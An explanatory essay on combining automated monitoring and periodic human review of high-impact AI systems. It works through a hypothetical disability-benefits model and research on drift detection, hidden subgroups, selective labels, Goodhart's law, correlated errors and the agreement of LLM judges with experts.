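# Human review alongside automated monitoring of high-impact AI systems

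## What automated monitoring and human review each do

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, who needs a medical scan or who gets a loan. They can check a system in use through automated monitoring and human review. An automated monitor is software that measures the running system and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit. Staff read the results on a dashboard. In human review, people read outputs, hear complaints and judge whether the organisation should go on using the system at all. US federal policy, banking supervisors and European law all call for some mixture of the two.

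The right balance between automated monitoring and monitoring that people validate is still unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's open questions. The paper was written for NIST, the US standards agency, and draws on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers.

### A month of disability claims

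A hypothetical government agency receives 40,000 claims for disability benefits a month and runs each claim's application form and medical records through a model. This month the model recommends approval for 10,000 claims, denial for 18,000 and a full examination by staff for the other 12,000. A language model also writes a one-page summary of each medical file. For claims recommended for approval or denial, an examiner, the official who decides claims, looks at the summary and then signs the recommendation or overrules it.

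The real US system is about five times as large. The Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), and the wait for a first decision grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024. Delays like these are why an agency would be tempted to use a model like the invented one. Social Security already screens new claims with a predictive model, though not to recommend denials, as the invented model does. Its model picks out claims where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is readily available, so that staff can take those first (Social Security Administration, 2024).

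Each claim gets a row in a log that records the time, inputs, model version, recommendation, summary, and what the examiner did. Later steps can use only what is in the log. Logging all of this is often difficult. The application form may sit on one server and the medical file on another, while the language model runs at an outside company (the provider; the agency is the deployer). Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they had trouble logging across scattered infrastructure like this.

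Every night a program turns the rows into measurements and compares each one with its limit. A limit needs a baseline, usually the test results from before launch or the first few months of use, and then someone has to decide how large a departure deserves attention. With a tight limit, staff wade through false alarms. With a loose one, real faults pass. At the end of the month the dashboard shows this:

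| Measurement | This month | Alert limit | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% | below 99.5% | no |
| Error rate, from 400 re-decided claims | 7% | above 8% | no |
| Drift score, format of medical records | 0.115 | above 0.10 | yes |
| Denials recommended, women and men | 47% and 43% | gap above 5 points | no |
| LLM-judge pass rate, from 2,000 summaries | 96% | below 95% | no |

Uptime is the share of the month in which the system was running, so 99.9% uptime means about 43 minutes of outage. Readers can infer from it that claims got an answer, but not that the answers were right, since a model that recommended denying every claim could have perfect uptime.

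The error rate is closer to what people want to know, but it is much harder to measure because it requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or real outcome against which an AI output can be scored. Here, senior examiners take a random sample of 400 from the 28,000 claims with a recommendation to approve or deny, and decide them again without seeing what the model recommended. They disagree with the model on 28 claims, or 7%. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5% to 9.5%, or 1,260 to 2,660 claims. The month's error rate may well have been over the 8% limit without triggering an alert.

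The senior examiners' decisions are only a stand-in for the correct ones. The final result after appeals is another possible standard, but it comes long after the month is over and is also imperfect. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that for many years some of the judges who hear US disability appeals granted 10% of claims and others 90%, a gap that has narrowed but not closed.

Drift is a change after deployment in the data, the system or its setting that can make earlier test results misleading. A drift score usually covers only the data. It compares the mix of inputs now with the mix at baseline. Suppose that at launch 20% of medical files arrived as structured electronic records and 80% as scans and free text, and that this month the split is 35% to 65%. A common score, the population stability index, takes each category's change in share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm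 of the new share over the old, and adds up the results:

0.15 × ln(0.35 / 0.20) + (−0.15) × ln(0.65 / 0.80) ≈ 0.084 + 0.031 = 0.115

The alert therefore means only that the files look different, not that the recommendations have got worse. They may have improved, since software handles structured records more easily.

Real agencies face this change. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing*, quotes an official on an exchange that gives the agency complete, structured records "within seconds or minutes". A subtler change is that AI now writes or edits some clinic records, so their wording could shift even if the patients stay the same. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, held a workshop in April 2026 on how this might alter the evidence Social Security receives.

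Detecting drift in the system or its setting requires other evidence. The provider may switch to a new language model, or a growing backlog may push examiners to sign faster. Maintenance also changes the system. The Social Security Administration routinely refines its screening model to reflect recent applicants, which keeps the model current but means that last year's tests were of a different model. GAO, the US government's auditor, reports a concern that the performance of AI bought from vendors may degrade over time.

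A subgroup rate is a measurement taken separately for each group. For example, the model might recommend denying 9,400 of 20,000 claims from women and 8,600 of 20,000 from men. The comparison shows how much results differ but not why, since women and men may be filing for different conditions. Subgroup rates can be calculated only for groups that the log records, and they are informative only when those groups are large enough. A rare illness may bring in only a dozen claims a month, too few for a meaningful percentage.

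An LLM judge is a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system. In the example, it receives 2,000 summaries with their medical files and marks each summary as faithful or not, and 1,920 pass. Its main advantage is that it can handle this volume. Real files can exceed 1,000 pages, and no team could read 2,000 of them in a month. But the score is one model's assessment of another model's work, so it is only as reliable as the judge's agreement with competent people, which the agency has to check separately.

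Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. This dashboard mostly covers the first two. It doesn't cover security or how examiners use the summaries. Monitoring large-scale impacts means checking whether a system benefits people, but workshop participants were still asking how to define impact.

The month ends with one alert, about a change that may be harmless. The best estimate is that the model got nearly 2,000 claims wrong, but these errors triggered no alert because someone had decided in advance that the agency could tolerate an 8% error rate. That decision may have been reasonable, but nothing on the dashboard helps determine whether it was.

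### Which systems count as high-impact

The example has the kind of stakes that US policy calls high-impact. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the White House budget director that agencies call M-25-21, applies the term to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That includes effects on rights or privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to things like credit, housing, employment and government services. The memorandum is still in force, and the Social Security Administration's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* cites it as the agency's governing policy, though the page uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

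Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding claims for critical federal benefits, diagnosing patients and, in law enforcement, producing risk assessments about individuals. The presumption can be overturned, and an official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition may say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Whether the safeguards apply then depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, read them narrowly, as described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work, because the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn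 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards, and added that a number of agencies already reason this way.

The office was writing about hiring, but its argument would also fit the benefits model, whose examiners sign every approval and denial. Whether the argument should apply there depends on how independently the examiners review the claims. If the agency has 70 examiners who each work 20 eight-hour days a month, the 28,000 recommendations leave them 24 minutes per claim, and some files run to over 1,000 pages. Examiners with so little time will lean on the summary, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Their review is then hard to call independent, so the model's output looks like a principal basis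 for the decision after all. Vought also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision.

If the agency wins this argument over definitions, its examiners' signatures will take the model out of the high-impact category, and the federal requirement for periodic human review of the system will no longer apply.

### Examiners, appeal judges and reviewers

People use "human review" for several different activities. In case-level oversight, a person checks or approves single outputs while the system runs, as when an examiner signs or overrules a recommendation. In an appeal, a person later decides a claim again, but only if the claimant asks. In the US, a state office reconsiders the claim first, and after that an administrative law judge can hold a hearing. In a periodic review, people carry out a scheduled examination of a whole AI system, its use and its effects.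 They then record a decision to keep the system as it is, change it, restrict it or switch it off. Vought lists the three as separate practices, each with an independent purpose.

A hypothetical fault in the benefits model shows why automated monitoring and human review are not interchangeable. The summarising software drops scanned notes from therapists whenever a file also contains structured hospital records. As structured records spread, the fault affects more files each month. It harms people with depression most, because most of their evidence is in those notes.

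The examiner sees a fluent summary with no visible gap and signs the denial. A claimant who appeals may win with a letter from the therapist, but the software keeps leaving out notes, and the people who never appealed stay denied. A reviewer who compares three months of successful appeals could notice that most concern mental illness and have the software fixed.

The automated monitors might have caught the fault before the reviewer did. The LLM judge could have caught it only if the scans were still in the file when it arrived. The drift alert correctly pointed to the format of the records, so a reviewer who took it seriously would have known where to look. The monitors are also faster, since they run every night, whereas a fault that wrongly denies 200 people a month can affect 1,200 before a half-yearly review begins. The example also assumes that the reviewer notices the pattern. We need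 evidence on whether real reviewers do, and some of it has to come from examiners and judges, whose work researchers have studied more closely.

### What a periodic review asks

Reviewers first need to know whether the system still serves its purpose. The agency adopted the model so that eligible people would get their money sooner. Even if the average time to a first decision has dropped from 200 days to 150, the wait for payment may have grown if enough eligible people were wrongly denied and won on appeal more than a year after applying. Reviewers can find this out by following those claimants. The dashboard could show it only if someone measured the time to a *correct* decision, which again requires ground truth.

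Reviewers also ask whether the people affected find the system's conduct acceptable. Suppose that past decisions taught the model to treat long gaps in medical treatment as a sign that a claim will fail. This may predict examiners' past decisions quite accurately, but the National Academy of Social Insurance points out that claimants can have thin records because they lack insurance, live far from a clinic or have been homeless. Such a claimant could fairly object that the model treats poverty as evidence of good health. Reviewers have to ask claimants and their representatives about such objections, because the log won't show them. Some claimants may also not want a model recommending denials at all, however accurate it is. The Academy's task force, which included claimants' representatives, disability groups and technologists, wants agencies to put human decision-making first in disability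 cases.

The remaining question is whether the system is lawful, and a change in the law can make an unchanged system unlawful. For example, a new regulation might bar the agency from counting jobs that a claimant held more than five years ago, while the model still gives weight to fifteen years of work history. The drift score would stay flat because the incoming claims would look the same as before. The error rate would also stay flat if the senior examiners kept applying the old rule out of habit. A lawyer who compared the regulation with the model's list of inputs could find the problem in an afternoon.

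## Why measurements leave some failures unseen

Other faults besides an outdated rule can leave the agency's dashboard almost unchanged, and for most of them a little arithmetic shows how.

### Small groups in a large average

Suppose the benefits model is wrong about 5% of the 40,000 claimants in a month, and the error rate then rises to 25% for 800 of them, perhaps those whose therapy notes the software drops. That group now has 200 errors instead of 40, which raises the total from 2,000 to 2,160 and the overall error rate from 5% to 5.4%. A sample of 400 claims is too small to distinguish that increase from chance.

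The usual remedy is to measure rates for each subgroup, but the log has no field for people whose evidence is mostly in scanned notes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

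A radiologist reading through the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. After a radiologist labelled the drains, the scores could be calculated separately, and the model scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The average mostly reflected patients already under treatment, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

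Hospitals' test data does not usually record whether a patient has a chest drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also about medical imaging, makes the general point that clinically important failures do not always match the categories developers have recorded.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

If 600 of 10,000 refused claimants appeal and 300 win, a dashboard that counts a refusal as wrong only when a judge overturns it will show an error rate of 3%. The 9,400 refusals without an appeal count as correct, although nobody has looked at them again. If 10% of them were also wrong, there would be another 940 errors, and the true error rate would be 12.4% (1,240 in 10,000).

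Half of the appealed refusals were wrong, but the agency can't assume the same is true of the rest, because people with strong cases or good lawyers may be more likely to appeal. Even if the judges are always right, the appeals alone are consistent with any error rate from 3% (no other refusal was wrong) to 97% (all the others were).

The selective labels problem arises when the true outcome is known only for some cases, often because the decision itself determines which ones. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

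D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan and the AI system predicted a default, the repayment records showed which was right. When the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. A lender that tracks only its own losses from defaults will therefore miss wrongful refusals of people who would have repaid, and those applicants bear most of the harm from these errors.

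Statisticians can recover some of the missing information. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. The more lenient judges release some defendants whom a stricter judge would have kept in jail, so those defendants' outcomes can be observed. D'Amour discusses a newer method, which randomly assigns cases to officers who see the AI's advice or to officers who don't, then compares the two groups. This can measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of the officers' decisions. For an AI system acting alone, it gives only a range for decision quality, because the system would approve some people whom every officer refused.

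The benefits agency can detect errors in refusals that nobody appealed, because its monthly random sample of re-decided claims includes them. Re-deciding cases doesn't solve the problem for bail or loans, where no expert can look up what a jailed defendant would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines a medical case in which treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. For patients without an observed outcome, the study scores its models against experts' judgements of what would have happened. Those judgements are imperfect, but they are the closest available substitute for ground truth.

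### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that monetary statistics stopped being useful guides once central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) applies this idea, now called Goodhart's law, to machine learning and gives Marilyn Strathern's popular wording of it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

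The benefits agency might pay the provider of its summarising software a bonus when the LLM judge passes more summaries. The judge fails a summary if any statement in it conflicts with the medical file. Short, vague summaries rarely conflict with anything, so the provider could raise the pass rate from 96% to 99% by producing more of them. Examiners would then receive less of the evidence, even though nobody had cheated and nearly all the summaries were faithful in the judge's sense.

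Mathematicians have worked out when this sort of thing should happen. Write the real goal as G and the measure as M, with a gap ξ between them:

G = M + ξ

Pushing M very high favours cases where M is high for the wrong reasons and the gap is therefore large and negative. How much this matters depends on how often large gaps occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the gap follows a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly. If extreme gaps are much more common than that, and also more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores a better score can go with a worse result.

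So Goodhart's law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. But the agency doesn't know which case it is in. To find out, it would have to measure the goal directly at least some of the time, for example by asking examiners whether the summaries contain what they need.

These results also concern cases where there is strong pressure to improve the measure. If the agency only monitors the pass rate and rewards no one for it, there is much less reason to expect trouble. Still, participants in the workshops Rao and colleagues drew on called Goodhart's law a major challenge even for organisations that have balanced their incentives carefully.

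### Decisions that change the evidence

A model's recommendations can change the outcomes that people later use to score it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The hospital then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit more.

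In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months. The model's AUC, here the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (counting ties as half), is 0.60. Under the new policy, the slow group still has 70 survivors, but the fast group, now untreated, has 30. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises to 0.70 because the model had predicted worse survival for the fast group.

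A useful model can also appear to get worse. If doctors give extra treatment to patients whom a model marks as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will have one. The AUC falls, and a hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a useful tool. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved their treatment decisions. Either they treat the same people as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference.

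The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody. It is unclear how well the results carry over to real hospitals, which are more complicated, but the basic mechanism doesn't seem to require unusual conditions. Suppose the benefits agency refuses people whom its model expects to return to work, and checks a year later how many did. Some of them will have taken jobs that damage their health because they had no benefit to live on, and the agency will count their refusals as correct.

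*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing whether predictions change outcomes by assigning the predictions at random, since any systematic difference in outcomes must then come from the predictions. Detecting small effects this way takes many people. By the paper's simplest formula, detecting a change in an outcome from 50% to 40% takes about 190 people per group, while a change from 50% to 49% takes about 19,200. An agency would also struggle to justify random recommendations about disability benefits. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. This seems the better test, because it measures whether people are better off.

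### Faults without a measurement

Each metric on the dashboard is there because somebody thought of a way the system could go wrong. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that engineers without a systematic list of failure types will test for whichever failures they happen to think of. They work for a software consultancy and draw on experience without presenting data, but their warning is hard to disagree with.

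Convenience further narrows the choice of what to measure. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The benefits agency's dashboard shows uptime because the servers record it automatically, but not whether claimants understand their refusal letters, because someone would have to ask them.

Changes in law or purpose are harder still to measure. Suppose the agency set its 8% limit for errors when claimants were waiting 200 days for a decision, and a faster answer seemed worth some extra mistakes. Three years later, the backlog is gone. The error rate is still 7%, so there is no alert, but the reason for tolerating that many errors no longer exists. Measuring the model's outputs more carefully would not reveal this, since the outputs haven't changed.

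### When a second check helps

How much a human reviewer adds to automated monitoring depends on whether the reviewer misses the same failures as the monitors.

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of 1,000 failures and a reviewer misses 40% of the same 1,000 failures. If their errors are independent, the reviewer also misses 40 of the 100 failures that got past the monitor, so the joint miss rate is 4%. Even this rather poor reviewer catches more than half of what the monitor missed. But if the reviewer misses every failure that the monitor misses, the joint miss rate is 10% and the review catches nothing new. In the best case, the reviewer catches all 100 and no failure goes undetected.

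*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the general formula:

joint miss rate = (monitor's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the monitor and the reviewer tend to miss the same failures. This can easily happen without any contact between them, because some failures are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 failures are hard and 800 are easy. The monitor misses 42% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, or 100 in total. The reviewer misses 80% of the hard ones and 30% of the easy ones, or 400 in total. If their errors are independent within each group, about 67 hard failures and 5 easy ones get past both. The joint miss rate is then 7.2%, which is closer to the worst case of 10% than to the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all failures.

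In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program that people had written independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) uses the experiment as a warning. Some recent papers still start by multiplying failure rates, which assumes independence. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) combines a person who misses 20% of hazards with an AI system that misses 40% and arrives at a joint failure rate of 8%. If the AI system also missed every hazard the person missed, the joint rate would be 20%.

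The evidence on whether people and AI systems tend to make the same errors is mixed. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a positive correlation between human and language-model errors, which was quite strong in a set of forecasting questions and more modest in a set of social science studies. But Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which physicians and language models differed more in their errors than the models differed from each other. A human reviewer may therefore be a better second check than another model, even if neither is fully independent.

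Any independence between human reviewers and models can disappear once one sees the other's answer. In 58 cases from a clinical trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors were also more similar to the model's when they had its help. In the benefits agency, the senior examiners who re-decide claims without seeing the recommendation are better placed to catch its errors than the examiners who sign it.

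A reviewer also has to look beyond the alerts. If the reviewer sees only the 900 failures that the monitor flagged and wrongly dismisses 40% of them as false alarms, 360 failures go uncorrected in addition to the 100 that produced no alert. That is 46% of all failures, compared with 10% if every flagged failure had been corrected without review.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flags 60% of detectable errors and staff check only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target. Adding ordinary human review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raises that to 25. If the AI flags every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reach the target without ordinary review and 27 with it. The researchers chose the detection and correction rates, so the results are evidence about where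 to put reviewers but little evidence of how good real reviewers are.

### Could every failure become a measurement?

A sceptic of human review could accept all of this and still argue that it is just a slow way of finding out what to automate next, because an engineer can turn any failure a person can recognise into a new measurement. Once the agency knows about the missing therapy notes, a short program can compare the number of scanned pages in each file with the number that reached the summariser. Once it knows that 800 claimants form a badly served group, it can add a field to the log and report their error rate separately. It can also have software compare the model's inputs with the current regulations every night. Each of these checks would cover all 40,000 claims, which no reviewer could do.

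I think this objection is largely right about failures that someone has already found.

Somebody or something has to discover a failure before a dashboard can track it. For example, a radiologist had to notice the chest drains before anyone could report separate scores for patients with and without them. But this supports human review only if the discoverer has to be human, and software can already do part of the work of discovery.

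Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple algorithm that clusters X-rays by how the model represents them. It partly recovered the radiologist's finding. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the algorithm failed to separate out the problem groups that a radiologist had labelled.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, with better results than the earlier software. In the chest X-rays, this method repeatedly found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Analysis by recorded details such as age and sex had found no group with accuracy that low. Among the skin lesions, the new method found a group of 738 on which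 the model was right only 5% of the time. All but 17 of these lesions were benign, so the model must have wrongly flagged hundreds of benign lesions as cancerous.

This work still needed people. The software formed its groups without using the correct diagnoses, but the researchers needed those diagnoses to calculate accuracy. The chest X-ray groups also didn't match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so someone would have to study the images to work out what the patients had in common. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that divides the work this way, with software proposing a group of related errors and a human labeller confirming which examples belong to it.

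Automated searches also produce false leads. If a log holds ten yes-or-no facts about each claimant, and a group can require "yes", require "no" or accept either for each fact, there are 59,049 possible groups. Testing them all at the usual 5% level could flag nearly 3,000 by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore recommends separating the search for patterns from the test of whether they are real. A statistician can automate this separation, so the need for it is a weak argument for human reviewers.

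Perhaps a second AI system could discover these failures. It could read three months of successful appeals as easily as a person could, and notice that most concern mental illness. But it might also miss the same failures as the first system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. An agency would find it hard to check whether its own models do this, because measuring shared error usually requires ground truth that is missing in deployment, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

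Writing about software security, Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that oversight needs independence, which need not come from a person. People have shared biases too, and a different kind of model or a simple rule-based program can provide independence for the faults it covers. The page counter, for example, has little in common with an LLM judge and would catch the missing notes even if the judge never did.

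This seems right for discovering faults. The theory supports a checker that makes different errors from the monitor and can get information from outside the log. A person or some software may fit that description, but a person who reads only the dashboard does not.

The case for people is stronger when a rule or purpose is in question. Software could show the agency that its backlog is gone and that the 8% limit was set when delays were long. Someone then has to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable now. Ghanem reserves this kind of decision for people, along with accountability and the power to halt a system. The reason is that people have the authority to decide, which would hold even if software were better at spotting the problem. It doesn't follow that people must also search for problems, or that they will decide well.

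We also can't work out from theory how often these failures occur. The figure of 12.4% wrong refusals came from assuming that 10% of the unappealed ones were wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the true figure would be 3.9%, and the dashboard's 3% would be a decent estimate. If 30% were wrong, the true figure would be 31.2%. Nor can theory establish how often human and machine errors overlap, and direct evidence on this is scarce even in medicine. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count, based on a hospital's own cases, of how often its unaided clinicians and a fixed version of a language model are both right or both wrong.

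## Controlled tests of automated monitors

Researchers can measure a monitor's miss rate if they know which failures are present, and the surest way to know is to plant them. They introduce faults into data or outputs that seem sound and count how often the monitor misses them. They also run the monitor on the untouched versions to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that trigger an alert.

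### Drift that accuracy doesn't reveal

Many drift detectors use a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed between two sets of data would be if nothing had changed. Suppose the benefits agency compares 500 medical files from launch with 500 from this month. Software turns each file into a list of numbers and calculates a distance between the two groups. A common distance measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when the groups overlap closely.

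Two batches from the same month would also differ a little. To find out how much, the software pools the 1,000 files, shuffles them into two random groups of 500 and recalculates the distance, repeating this 999 times. If 9 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. An agency that sets its limit at 0.05 will get a false alarm from about one unchanged batch in 20. If it tests a new batch every night, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month.

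Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied a two-sample test to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, where a model checked the images for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the mix of patients changed abruptly, but the model's average AUC barely changed. The two-sample test detected the shift after a delay, while a hospital tracking only accuracy would have missed it.

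It is less clear that the hospital needed the alarm. The model may have coped with the new patients, and Kore and colleagues note that the changes were obvious to radiologists. But the AUC could have hidden some harm, because it was an average over many findings and software had extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports.

The researchers couldn't estimate a miss rate from one pandemic, so they also created artificial drift by filling part of a new sample with one type of patient. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected the drift when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the new sample, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. Sample size also mattered a lot. The test detected extra men once they made up 40% of a 4,000-image sample, which a small clinic might need months to collect, but never detected them with 500 images.

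Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examined whether alarms from automated monitors are related to harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and gave them to two public models. One monitor tested for changes in each model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an image before its final step, and another tested for changes in the model's outputs. The representation monitor detected 97% of the alterations and the output monitor detected 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor gave a false alarm in one or two of 30 trials per model.

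Badea and colleagues then constructed six changes that altered the representation but left every output the same, so the changes couldn't affect a diagnosis. The representation monitor, which looks far better on these figures, raised an alarm for all six, while the output monitor raised none. In a follow-up with two other models, the researchers made six direct shifts to the outputs. The output monitor caught the four largest, which made the predictions worse, and the representation monitor missed all six.

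The alterations were artificial, and the first two models failed a quality standard that the researchers had set in advance, although the two in the follow-up passed theirs. Still, the result seems to apply to the benefits agency, whose drift score covers only the format of medical files. Testing the recommendations as well would help staff decide which alerts to investigate first.

### False alarms and small batches

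The agency's drift score, the population stability index, works badly on small batches. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records and ran five detectors each day. With 50 records a day and no drift, the index crossed its usual limit of 0.2 on all 30 days. It crossed the limit on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day, and never with 300.

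Most of this is due to chance. The index sorts records into ten bins, so 50 records leave about five in each, and random variation alone gives a single column an average score of roughly 0.18. With 14 columns, at least one is very likely to cross the limit. The agency has 40,000 files a month, so chance has little effect on its overall score, but it would make a separate score for a small group unreliable.

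Singh also planted drift by gradually raising the ages in the records by 5 to 20 years. The MMD detector gave almost no false alarms, but it missed nearly all of this drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one column at a time, performed best. It detected up to 90% of drift days and gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30. These figures come from one dataset, with drift in one column and mostly default settings. Singh also credits a stricter threshold with cutting false alarms, but the tables show the same counts with and without it.

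Some newer detectors try to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model worse. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) sample many slightly different versions of a model's final layer, all compatible with its training data, and measure how much the versions disagree on new cases. Unusually wide disagreement suggests that the new cases are unlike those the model was trained on. The method needs no correct answers collected after deployment.

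Researchers compared their own monitoring method with seven others on three datasets where the model was known to get worse, allowing a false-alarm rate of 10%. With 50 new cases, their method detected the decline 69% of the time in heart-disease records, 74% in everyday photographs and 99% in microscope slides. The heart-disease figure varied widely between runs. One of the other methods detected the decline 98% of the time in the heart-disease records and 4% in the photographs.

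The new method also did well on hospital records. It gave few false alarms over several years in which the accuracy of a model predicting deaths barely changed, and it raised an alarm when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients.

When correct answers arrive quickly, software can monitor a model's error rate directly. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors that do this on 16 datasets with known drift points. The detectors generally did worst when drift was gradual. In one gradual case, one detector missed 40%, 70% or 80% of the changes, depending on which model's errors it was monitoring. So an agency can't assume that a published miss rate holds for its own system.

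### Scoring an LLM judge against experts

An LLM judge needs a rubric, a written list of what to look for. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with ratings people had given the same work. Each judge received a piece of work, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, with one criterion and a set of permitted answers, and returned a verdict and an explanation. The software shuffled the answers because an option's position in the list can affect a language model's choice.

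Simple agreement can be misleading. If a judge and an expert each pass 96% of summaries but pick the failures at random, they will still agree on 92% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge and the expert agreed on 95% of the summaries, kappa would be only about 0.35.

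*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, with large differences between tasks, rubrics and models. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to patients' questions about surgery (kappa 0.85). The task was well structured, with explicit criteria.

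An automated judge can also agree with experts more closely than another human does. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares ratings of 640 answers to questions about eye problems. On accuracy, the judge's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79, while a trainee doctor's was 0.66. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a panel of language models agreed with a panel of cancer experts (0.67) more closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.36 to 0.43). That comparison somewhat favors the models, because pooling evens out individual differences and 0.67 was the best result among several voting rules.

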